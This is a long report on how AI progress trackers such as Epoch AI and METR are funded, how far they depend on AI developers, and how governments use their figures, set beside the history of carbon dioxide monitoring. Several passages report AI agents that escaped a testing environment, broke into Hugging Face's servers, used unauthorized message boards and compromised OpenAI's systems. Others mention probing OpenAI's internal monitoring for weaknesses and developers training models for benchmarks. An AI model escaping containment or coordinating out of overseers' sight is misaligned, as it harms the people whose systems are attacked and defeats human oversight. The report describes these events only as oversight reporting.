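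Meta, one of the world's richest companies, owned the site when it closed and could easily have afforded to run it, so the likely cause was a loss of interest. The best evidence comes from a discussion of a post by Niels (2026), an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An anonymous commenter there, who claimed to have arranged the purchase and managed the site at Meta, wrote that Meta had abandoned its mission and "let the original community resource rot." Because the commenter is anonymous, readers may reasonably doubt this account of Meta's motive.

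Papers with Code's open license allowed others to save much of its content. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds the tables of test results and about 300,000 links between papers and code, taken from files that Hugging Face says date from the end of July. Other material was harder to trace. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a user named Arnaud wrote that he could not find datasets he had put on the site. He found only one discussion of the closure, and nobody in it knew what would happen to the datasets.

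In June 2026 Niels launched a new version at a different address. He used AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, and checked the results himself. The new site covered mainly prominent papers at first, so it did not immediately continue the old series. The missing eleven months could in principle be recovered because the papers still exist.

Hugging Face closed its own tracker, the Open LLM Leaderboard, in March 2025. The leaderboard ran the same tests on language models that anyone could download, and it had covered more than 11,000 models since 2023, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. The company had replaced the tests once, in June 2024, when scores on the first set were leveling off.

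In a post, burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several specialized ones that other groups ran. Sharing the work, burtenshaw argued, was more sustainable than relying on one company to test every model. That argument is reasonable on cost, but separate leaderboards can't show how the same models compare on the same tests. A reader who had entered his own models replied that small developers no longer had anywhere to compare their work with the official figures.

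Hugging Face still publishes the result files, and its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* preserves those from the first version. But to continue the series, somebody would have to pay for the expensive computing needed to test each new model. The Allen Institute for AI made a similar choice the same spring. It posted a notice on its *Leaderboards* that they would stop accepting entries in mid-May 2025 but that past results would stay visible.

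The EFF's project came closest to losing a sponsor the way Keeling repeatedly did. Meta, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute each both hosted and sponsored their trackers, so when they withdrew support, the trackers had no other sponsor to turn to.

### Budgets and risks beside the carbon dioxide record

The figures below come from different years, without an adjustment for inflation.

| Program | Yearly cost | Main source of money | Typical commitment |
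|---|---|---|---|
| Scripps carbon dioxide program | About $700,000 until 2010; $350,000 in 2013 | Federal grants, with some private gifts | A few years |
| NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory | Part of the $102.3 million that the White House hoped to save on NOAA's climate research | Congress | One year |
| Epoch AI | $5 million in 2025 | Coefficient Giving | General grants 10 to 18 months apart |
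| METR | $8.2 million in 2024 | Many donors, in unequal and mostly undisclosed amounts | Varies; the largest known gift equals two years' costs |
| AI Index | Not stated | Stanford HAI, donors and companies | Not stated |
| Artificial Analysis | Not stated | Customers and investors | Not stated |

The October 2026 grant to Epoch would have funded the Scripps program for about 32 years at its 2010 budget. A fairer comparison would include NOAA's spending on the observatory, a global network and the reference gases. Even so, the AI trackers are fragile for reasons other than a shortage of money.

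Scripps has had less money but more kinds of sponsor, though most of the large sums came from one national government. Epoch depends even more on one foundation, and its main risk is losing most of its donations if that foundation changes its strategy.

Cuts to public funding also come with more warning, as the long dispute in Congress over NOAA's laboratory shows. A foundation can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason, and a company can close a website in an afternoon. But foundations can also give money quickly. Epoch received $22.7 million in a month when NOAA's laboratory was still waiting for Congress to settle its budget.

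METR's wider base of donors would help if one left, but would help less if a fall in technology stocks hit many of them together. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support both METR and Epoch. The trackers also fund one another. METR funded a software engineering test that Epoch is building, and the AI Index commissioned research from Epoch. If Epoch closed, the Index would lose its source for most of its figures on models and computing hardware.

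The amount of data lost if a tracker closes depends on what it measures. Others could reconstruct many of Epoch's compute estimates later, but if METR stopped testing for a year, the record could permanently lack results for models released and withdrawn in that year.

Unpaid work might keep a basic series going. Epoch's founders were volunteers when they assembled their first database, and a smaller team could still maintain a list of the largest models. But a funder probably shouldn't count on this, because updates to the EFF's tracker stopped within a year even though its data and code were open and the EFF had asked for help.

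A few sponsors have paid for both kinds of monitoring. Eric and Wendy Schmidt have given to Scripps twice, and their philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, supports METR and paid for a pilot of Epoch's test using unsolved mathematical problems. The Electric Power Research Institute, which gave Keeling's team a grant in 1982, commissioned a report from Epoch in 2024 and 2025 on how much electricity AI training will need. Power companies plan decades ahead, so they could use both the carbon dioxide data and the electricity forecast. The National Science Foundation has also funded both kinds of monitoring, if the wiki's list of the AI Index's partners is correct.

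The institute's two payments also bought different kinds of work. In 1982 it helped continue an existing series, while its payment to Epoch bought a report on a question that mattered to utilities at the time. Other clients have likewise ordered tests and studies on questions that mattered to them. Such projects bring in money and attention, but they don't pay for the dull work of updating last year's database. Of Coefficient Giving's nine grants to Epoch, only the ones for general support and the $2.74 million for tracking data centers clearly pay for that work.

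A funder who wants a lasting AI record could therefore do more good by promising a modest sum each year for ten years than by commissioning another report. At Epoch's 2025 spending, $500,000 a year would cover a tenth of its costs. That could pay a few people to keep updating the main database while Epoch looked for another sponsor, though it would not replace Coefficient Giving's funding.

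## How far each monitor stands from the parties it measures

Scripps and NOAA can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so anyone with a flask and a good analyzer can sample it far from the companies that emit it. AI trackers often depend on developers, who can withhold details about a model, refuse access to it or forbid trackers from publishing their results.

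| Measurement | What it requires from the measured party | How that party can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | Nothing | Lobby against the monitor's funding |
| Epoch's estimates of data center capacity | Little, since satellites photograph the sites | Disclose less about the equipment inside |
| Epoch's estimates of training compute | Published details of the model, or hints | Stop publishing them |
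| Test scores of released models | The access that any customer can buy | Withdraw the model, or train it for the test |
| METR's work on unreleased models | Private access and help from the company's staff | Refuse, narrow the subject or remove details from the report |

Training compute is closer to a country's emissions inventory, which officials compile partly from companies' own reports, than to a reading at Mauna Loa.

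A monitor's ties to the party it measures do the most harm when nobody else can repeat the measurement. If a sponsor had persuaded Scripps to understate the rise in carbon dioxide, others could have caught the change by comparing its readings with NOAA's. Outsiders can't check results this way when a test's questions are secret, as they were for the test OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

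FrontierMath is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, which can take experts hours or days to solve. Epoch keeps nearly all of them private, because a model that had seen the answers in training could repeat them without being able to do the mathematics. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them into common online editors.

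Epoch AI approached several possible funders for its FrontierMath benchmark before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would measure. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor.

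Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model on December 20. For about six weeks, readers of Epoch's paper didn't know who had paid for the test. OpenAI then advertised that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model. Epoch added OpenAI to the paper and announced the partnership, but still didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

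The arrangement became a scandal in January 2025. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Epoch had not actively told the contributors about the funding. It said most of them believed that only Epoch would run the test and that the problems would stay fully private. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported more than 60 contributors. Meyer (2025) covered the reaction in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

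The contributors had a fair complaint even if OpenAI never misused any of the problems. They had accepted strict secrecy to keep the problems away from AI developers, but OpenAI already had them. Some might have declined the work, or asked for different terms, if they had known who the client was.

Epoch AI admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough. Its contract prevented a public announcement but allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote in June 2025 that Epoch had mistakenly told only the contributors who asked.

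### Whether access could have raised the score

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to Epoch. A developer with the answers can still gain an advantage by scoring several versions of a model and announcing the best result. Suppose ten versions would each solve 20% of such problems in the long run, and their results on the 300 problems varied independently. The best score would typically be between 23% and 24% by chance alone. That gain of three to four points is an advantage over a rival without the answers, but it is far too small to explain a jump from 2% to 25%.

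Epoch planned to use the 50 problems with hidden solutions as a check, because a model that had learned the other 250 answers should do noticeably worse on them. Epoch was still finishing the set of 50 when it published the terms, so it couldn't have used them to check o3's score in December. The set is also so small that the comparison would reveal only a large unfair advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its scores on the 50 and the 250 can easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance.

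In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3, and the model scored about 10%, less than half the score OpenAI had advertised. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* gives two innocent reasons for the gap: OpenAI had announced the score of a prerelease version, and Epoch had changed the set of problems since then. We can't tell from the result whether access to the solutions helped in December, but Epoch was willing to publish a score unfavorable to its client.

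Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. A narrow lead on this test is therefore weak evidence in a comparison between an OpenAI model and a rival.

### What Epoch changed afterward

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. By June 2025 it had also committed to keeping ownership of the problems in future benchmarks and offering AI companies equal access. Tier 4, the harder second set of problems that OpenAI commissioned, stayed under the old arrangement, with OpenAI the only AI company with access.

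People can now read the disclosure without visiting Epoch's website. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) includes a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

A newer Epoch test avoids much of the problem by using mathematics that nobody has solved, so there is no list of solutions for a sponsor to see in advance. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for these open problems, Epoch writes a program, called a verifier, to check proposed solutions. Companies can pay to use the verifiers, and Epoch commits to grant access uniformly and never exclusively. But Epoch still earns money from companies it measures, and a small developer may find the fee harder to pay than OpenAI does.

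OpenAI remains a client of Epoch AI, whose published list of collaborations includes two jobs with the company in 2026, a verifier for Open Problems and an audit of FrontierMath's data. The audit found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. That would be about 147 of the 350 problems in all four tiers. The corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar.

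The stable rankings are evidence against the suspicion that an audit involving OpenAI, which owns the problems, would favor OpenAI's models. But whatever OpenAI's motives, secrecy gave outside mathematicians little chance to find the many errors earlier, because Epoch had released only 12 of the 350 problems.

### Epoch's other clients, its shares and its former staff

Epoch has also worked for three of OpenAI's competitors. It wrote a joint report with Google DeepMind in 2024 and 2025 and evaluated models for DeepMind in 2025. In 2026 it tested DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, whose problems OpenAI owns. It also evaluated models for xAI in 2025 and ran a small pilot of a new test for Anthropic in 2024. Working for several rivals makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't remove an interest they share, such as wanting AI progress to look fast.

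Before accepting a job, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable and whether the work will become public. It sometimes accepts work that won't become public, such as advising governments on sensitive subjects. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, though it will point out a policy's likely effects.

The FrontierMath scandal arose because OpenAI controlled the problems and the announcement of its own role. Epoch was always free to publish whatever scores it found, so editorial independence alone would not have prevented the scandal. The later promises on ownership and disclosure address its cause more directly than editorial independence does.

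Epoch's investments in semiconductor and AI stocks create a different conflict of interest. Investors read Epoch's estimates of chip sales and data center growth, so an unexpectedly high figure could in principle raise the value of its shares. The effect of one chart on a diversified portfolio is probably tiny, but readers can't confirm that because Epoch's explanation of the policy doesn't name the companies or give the amounts. Epoch could publish its holdings once a year at almost no cost.

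Some of Epoch's staff have left to start AI companies. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder who had answered critics of FrontierMath on Epoch's behalf, left with three other employees to found Mechanize, a startup that creates data for automating work. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left earlier to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. The two companies reflect very different views of what people should do about AI, so the departures don't suggest that Epoch has one agenda. But they do mean that an employee estimating a developer's compute may hope to sell that developer something later. Sevilla wrote that Epoch might negotiate a fair price when departing staff want to make money from work they did there.

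### Company employees on the AI Index's committee

Five of the AI Index's 18 steering committee members work for companies, according to the affiliations Stanford HAI lists in the 2026 edition.

| Member | Company | Other affiliation | Chapters that credit the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | Anthropic | OECD | None |
| Terah Lyons | JPMorgan Chase | None listed | None |
| James Manyika | Google | University of Oxford | Economy, science |
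| Juan Carlos Niebles | Salesforce | Stanford University | Technical performance |
| Yoav Shoham | AI21 Labs | Stanford University | Research and development, technical performance |

Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs develop language models, and Salesforce sells AI software to businesses. JPMorgan is a bank, so its interest is closer to a customer's.

There is a good case for having people from industry on the committee. Industry produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, and the people who build models often learn before academics do that a test has become too easy or that developers have begun training for it. They also know what data AI companies hold and might agree to share. Without them, the committee could spend a year on a measure the industry had stopped using.

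The committee helps decide what the Index measures, which is a greater concern than the possibility that a member would falsify a number. Choosing one coding test over another can put a different company first even when every score is correct. The 2026 edition reports, for example, that Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese competitor by 2.7% in March. Clark isn't credited as a contributor to the chapter on technical performance, but two other committee members with company jobs are.

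Thirteen members list no company, and the co-chairs criticized developers in their introduction, writing that the leading laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. Printing each member's employer also helps readers look for bias, although it doesn't reveal shares or consulting fees, which academics may have too.

### What METR needs from developers

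OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have let METR use their models for free. Barnes has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that several developers give it this access even when it isn't evaluating their models. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments of companies.

METR could pay for some of this help itself. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for a lot of ordinary access to released models. But it can't get access to an unreleased model without the developer's consent, and the developer sets conditions.

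Those conditions were once very restrictive. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks readers not to call that work an audit, partly because METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Some later agreements required METR to submit its reports to the company for approval.

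METR obtained better terms for a pilot study in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. The companies gave METR the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and private information about how they used and monitored AI. They received a draft of METR's public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

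A company could remove private information about itself from the report, and METR mentioned the removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the study without the public knowing, at any time before it approved private information for publication. There's no evidence that any did, but a reader of such a report can't tell whether a study of four companies began with five and lost the one with the worst results.

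METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It objected to relatively few of their redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between them, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true ordinarily, since the company can release its model without METR, but less so after an accident, when people won't accept a company's own account of what happened.

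In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI removed some details from the report, but METR stated that none were important to its conclusions except where the text said so.

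The agreement with OpenAI also limited the subject of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. The agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigation covered neither. Readers can rely on the report for what the agents did that week, but not for how OpenAI let the problem develop.

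METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers would be unlikely to share their secrets without such protections, but the secrecy means that few people, even inside METR, can check the work before it is published.

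The time-horizon chart depends on developers less than these investigations do, because METR can test most models once they are on sale. But The Star reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to outdo each other's time horizons, which gives both companies a motive to influence the chart by training their models on tasks similar to METR's.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

An evaluator working inside a company depends on employees who know where the records are and can explain them. Tomek Korbak, METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, did this during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed him and two other members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about a month after METR's report came out.

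Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports different accounts from the other two. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

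OpenAI denied this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's statement that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, and an employee can break a legitimate rule while doing useful work.

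In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside investigators, which the company was still developing. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see. They asked the company to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

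OpenAI's work with METR remained publicly visible. On October 22, METR published the results of a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new ones. This is only modestly reassuring, because the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

The firings could affect METR's access even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees who don't know which conversations might cost them their jobs will probably answer an investigator's questions more cautiously, and METR might never find out what they held back. The three also requested clear written rules for employees who deal with outside evaluators, which would reduce that risk without requiring OpenAI to reopen their cases.

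### Industry money and political pressure in carbon dioxide monitoring

Carbon dioxide monitoring also had conflicts of interest. Car and oil companies, whose products emit the gas, helped pay for some of Charles David Keeling's first measurements. The American Institute of Physics history mentions no attempt by the companies to influence his results.

This is weak evidence that industry money is harmless, because those companies were funding smog research, not research on the greenhouse effect. The electricity industry had more at stake when it gave Keeling's team a grant in 1982, but it was a minor sponsor, and NOAA was already measuring the same air. OpenAI had far more control over FrontierMath, because it owned the problems and no other organization had a copy to test with.

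The most serious pressure on the record came from the government that paid for it. In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to end the Department of Energy's carbon dioxide monitoring, while the energy secretary was telling people that global warming was not a real problem. It forced out Edward Frieman, who had agreed to rescue Keeling's work, and David Slade. Spencer Weart, who wrote the institute's history, is openly hostile to the administration's politics, but he notes that it was cutting environmental research at every agency, not only the carbon dioxide measurements.

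A government that sponsors climate measurements has a stake in the results. It regulates and taxes fossil fuels, its armed forces burn them, and evidence of rising carbon dioxide can be politically inconvenient. The recent proposals to close NOAA's laboratory show that this conflict persists. In 1981, however, the pressure was on the budget, and the published concentrations did not depend on the energy secretary's approval. The pressure was also public, so Congress and the press could resist it.

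An AI developer can limit a measurement more quietly, by not sharing a model that outsiders don't know exists. Other laboratories can't measure that model themselves. If the United States stopped measuring carbon dioxide, scientists in Australia could still sample the same atmosphere, but only OpenAI can let someone test an OpenAI model that has never left the company's computers.

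## Which governments and scientific bodies rely on the figures

In July 2026 a United Nations panel published its first scientific assessment of AI. The assessment's charts of test scores, AI capability, company revenue and data center spending all came from Epoch AI, and one also showed METR's time horizons, a measure METR had introduced 15 months earlier. The carbon dioxide record took almost three decades to receive comparable international recognition, but by then governments were running much of the monitoring themselves.

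### How the carbon dioxide record gained official standing

In 1960, Charles David Keeling published the first evidence that atmospheric carbon dioxide was rising. The dates below, except the last, come from the American Institute of Physics.

| Step | Year | Years after first result |
|---|---|---|
| A panel advising the US president recommends decades of monitoring | 1965 | 5 |
| NOAA takes over the Mauna Loa Observatory | 1973 | 13 |
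| Congress gives NOAA a national climate program, and NOAA adds ten flask-sampling stations around the world | From 1978 | 18 |
| The World Meteorological Organization sets up the Global Atmosphere Watch | 1989 | 29 |
| The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes its first assessment | 1990 | 30 |

The 1965 panel had only about seven years of readings. Keeling was one of the five scientists who wrote the panel's appendix on carbon dioxide, and Roger Revelle, who had hired him, led the group. Their endorsement of the data was therefore not an outside check.

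Governments later took on duties, and NOAA had to keep an observatory open and send flasks around the world. People had hoped that other countries would start their own programs, but few did, so for years NOAA's was the only one with truly global coverage. The Global Atmosphere Watch then added to NOAA's network, and in 1995 NOAA became the central calibration laboratory for carbon dioxide.

The IPCC, which governments created in 1988 to assess published research, takes no measurements. It uses the carbon dioxide record to work out how much of humanity's emissions stays in the air, and how strongly the gas warms the planet. Its 2001 report gave a simple formula for the second calculation:

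extra heating = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square meter

where C is the present concentration and C₀ is the concentration before industrialization, about 280 ppm. At 420 ppm the answer is about 2.2 watts per square meter. An error of 0.18 ppm, the size of the one NOAA corrected in 2021, would change that by only about 0.1%.

So a reading in ppm has a known physical consequence, and officials can tell whether it is accurate enough for their purpose. Nobody has a comparable formula for turning training compute or a time horizon into a level of risk.

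### What two official reports take from the AI trackers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence on advanced AI for governments that asked for a shared assessment at a summit in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. The report came out in February, and the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published the UN assessment in July. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the group behind the February report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

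| Data | Where it appears | Source | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on difficult tests | Both reports | Epoch AI | How fast are models improving? |
| Training compute since 2012 | Safety report | Epoch AI | How much further could developers scale up by 2030? |
| Time horizons | Both reports | METR | When might AI agents complete projects lasting days? |
| AI companies' revenue | Both reports | Epoch AI | Is demand keeping up with investment? |
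| Spending on data centers | UN report | Epoch AI | How concentrated is AI development? |
| Notable models by country | UN report | AI Index, counting Epoch's database | Which countries build leading models? |

Bengio and colleagues use the 5-fold annual growth in training compute to describe what developers could do by 2030. Their chapter summary says compute could grow 125-fold, while the main text says about 3,000-fold. Both numbers probably come from the same rate applied over different periods, since 5-fold annual growth gives 125-fold growth after three years and 3,125-fold after five. Officials who quote the report correctly could therefore cite figures that differ by a factor of about 25.

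The safety report's list of key developments leaves out a qualification to METR's results. It says that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take people half an hour. Here "reliably" means an 80% success rate in METR's data, and Bengio and colleagues concede later in the report that this is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions. A minister who reads only the list would expect agents to fail far less often than one time in five.

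The report was also out of date when it appeared. It listed the best models' 50% time horizon as just over two hours, which was GPT-5's result, but METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at about five hours. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that reviews such as theirs are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

An outdated growth rate distorts projections more than an outdated horizon does. The report projects that agents will complete tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. Six doublings would raise the horizon from half an hour to 32 hours, or four working days. That would take three and a half years at seven months per doubling but two years at four months, which is closer to METR's later estimate for recent models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a range of four to seven months, which is a better guide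 for planning a training program or a budget.

The UN report contains small errors. It attributes 59 notable models in 2025 to the United States, 35 to China and 13 to the rest of the world. These add up to 107, but the AI Index counted 102, probably because it lists some models under more than one country. According to a label on the UN's capability chart, METR's time horizons have been doubling "almost 50% faster" since October 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the source for the chart, puts the acceleration at 40%, and the two doubling times printed on the chart, 6.6 and 4.6 months, give 43%.

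The UN panel uses rising scores on the FrontierMath test as evidence of progress. The caption credits Epoch but doesn't mention that OpenAI owns the problems and has access to most of the solutions, which is a more serious omission. Governments that learn about AI mainly from the UN report would need that disclosure more than most readers.

The two reports agree on the broad trend, but they share a chair and several sources, and the UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly. Some of the trackers' people also worked on the safety report. Anson Ho of Epoch was in its writing group, and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Raymond Perrault, the AI Index's co-chair, reviewed it informally. They were well placed to catch a misuse of their data, as Keeling was in 1965, but less likely to question how they had collected it.

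Neither report gives a tracker any official standing. Both carry disclaimers that they don't necessarily represent the views of the governments or the UN, and neither requires Epoch or METR to keep producing its figures. In that respect, the AI trackers are roughly where Keeling's record was in 1965.

### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute has also entered the law. Three sets of rules use a threshold to decide which models or developers deserve extra attention.

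| Rule | Threshold | What followed from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations | Developers had to tell the government about training and safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties on testing, security and reporting |
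| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | 10^26 operations | Developers have duties on transparency and incident reporting, which are stricter for those with annual revenue above $500 million |

None of the three texts names Epoch, and its data do not readily explain the thresholds, despite the common claim that the data determined them. The White House issued its order in October 2023, and European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December. Both could consult the same public estimates, yet they chose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. Epoch's data show compute growing fairly steadily through both values, with no break at either.

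The American order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That number reflected a judgment that a small model trained on biological data might be as worrying as a far larger general one, and it could not have been derived from trends in compute.

Lawmakers who want a rule to cover only the largest models need to know how large those models are. OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so anyone drafting a threshold in 2023 had to depend on outside estimates, and Epoch's were among the best known. Drafters may well have used Epoch's data to see which developers each possible threshold would cover, but they still had to decide which ones the rule should cover.

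Epoch AI also makes no policy recommendations. It says it might estimate how many developers a threshold would affect, and point out that lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep that number small. The American thresholds are ten times the European one. If the compute of the largest models grows 5-fold a year, it grows tenfold in only about 17 months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 in 2024 would have to reach about 6 × 10^27 by 2028 to keep applying only to models of the same rank.

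That forecast requires only a growth rate, but deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold requires an accurate figure for its total compute. Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole range is above the European threshold, so EU officials could be fairly confident that the model had crossed it. California's threshold falls within the range, so officials there couldn't tell from the estimate whether the state's law applied.

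The laws may also include more compute than Epoch does. The AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, including compute used to produce artificial training data, which Epoch has no firm rule for counting. SB 53 includes compute from later rounds of training. A model could therefore exceed a legal threshold even if Epoch's database puts it below that threshold.

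A regulator can reasonably use an estimate from Epoch to decide whether to question a developer, but the estimate is a poor basis for a fine. The developer knows its own total and has a duty to report it, so the outside estimate is useful mainly when the developer has disclosed nothing.

### Epoch's work for the EU and Britain

Epoch lists consultations for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025, and technical consultations in 2026 for the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The EU consultations came about two years after the Act was adopted, so they can't have helped set its 10^25 threshold, but they could still affect how the office interprets the threshold or whether the European Commission changes it.

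Outsiders can't tell, because the list gives neither the questions nor the advice, and Epoch AI doesn't publish all its work for governments. Epoch says it prefers to work with organizations that make important decisions about AI, especially governments, because they give useful feedback on what to study.

Officials may reasonably want private advice when they need to ask an awkward question about a named company or test an idea before announcing it. But unpublished advice can't earn scientific authority, because nobody else can check it. A short public note on the subject of each contract, without sensitive details, would let readers see whether Epoch had advised on a rule that depends on its own estimates.

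### The proposal for governments to do the monitoring

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) proposed that governments measure AI themselves. Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, wrote it with Jack Clark, who was already at Anthropic.

Whittlestone and Clark argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments even though researchers had worked on the underlying methods in public for more than a decade. They thought the occasional expert meetings that officials relied on were too slow, and wanted governments to collect data on AI routinely, as they already do for inflation and road traffic.

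Whittlestone and Clark proposed monitoring both the AI systems already in use and the research likely to lead to new ones. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such audits continuously instead of occasionally. To monitor research, officials could count papers, follow test scores and watch where developers were using large amounts of compute, as an early warning of who might soon release a powerful system. The thresholds of 2023 and 2024 are based on similar reasoning.

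Governments could pay universities and companies to do part of the work, but Whittlestone and Clark thought officials should set the objectives and keep the main datasets and tools. They argued that this would make the results fit officials' decisions, give the civil service people who understood AI, and let the government reuse the tools for new questions. They also worried that outside trackers, such as the AI Index, lacked access to government data and that some might not last. Papers with Code and other trackers have since closed, which supports the second concern.

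They also saw a risk on the government side, where a new measurement body might produce figures that no department needed. They therefore recommended small pilot projects, such as mapping who controls the world's AI chips, data and talent, each with a named official waiting for the results.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three consequences if governments didn't act. Companies would deploy harmful systems that governments couldn't properly assess, a widening gap in knowledge would lead to hurried laws, and others would do the monitoring, most likely with funding from companies that shaped it to their commercial interests. The last prediction was partly right. Outsiders did take on the monitoring, but philanthropic donors have paid for most of Epoch's and METR's work. The prediction better fits Artificial Analysis, which depends on customers and investors, and OpenAI's commissioning of FrontierMath.

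The proposal now looks too modest in one respect. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to get only the information from companies that an ordinary customer could get. That would leave out models that companies use internally before release, and a government following the proposal literally would have seen less than METR did in its 2026 study of four developers.

### What governments measure in 2026

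Britain has come closest to an official data series on AI capability. The government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the institute's first public analysis of the results. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

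These are the institute's own tests, so they provide a check on METR's finding of rapid exponential growth. The check is rough because the two teams use different tasks, and a doubling time of eight months on one set needn't match seven months on another. To become a record like NOAA's, the institute's series would need regular editions and some tests that stay the same across editions. The institute would also have to publish enough about its methods for others to assess them, which is difficult when the tests concern national security.

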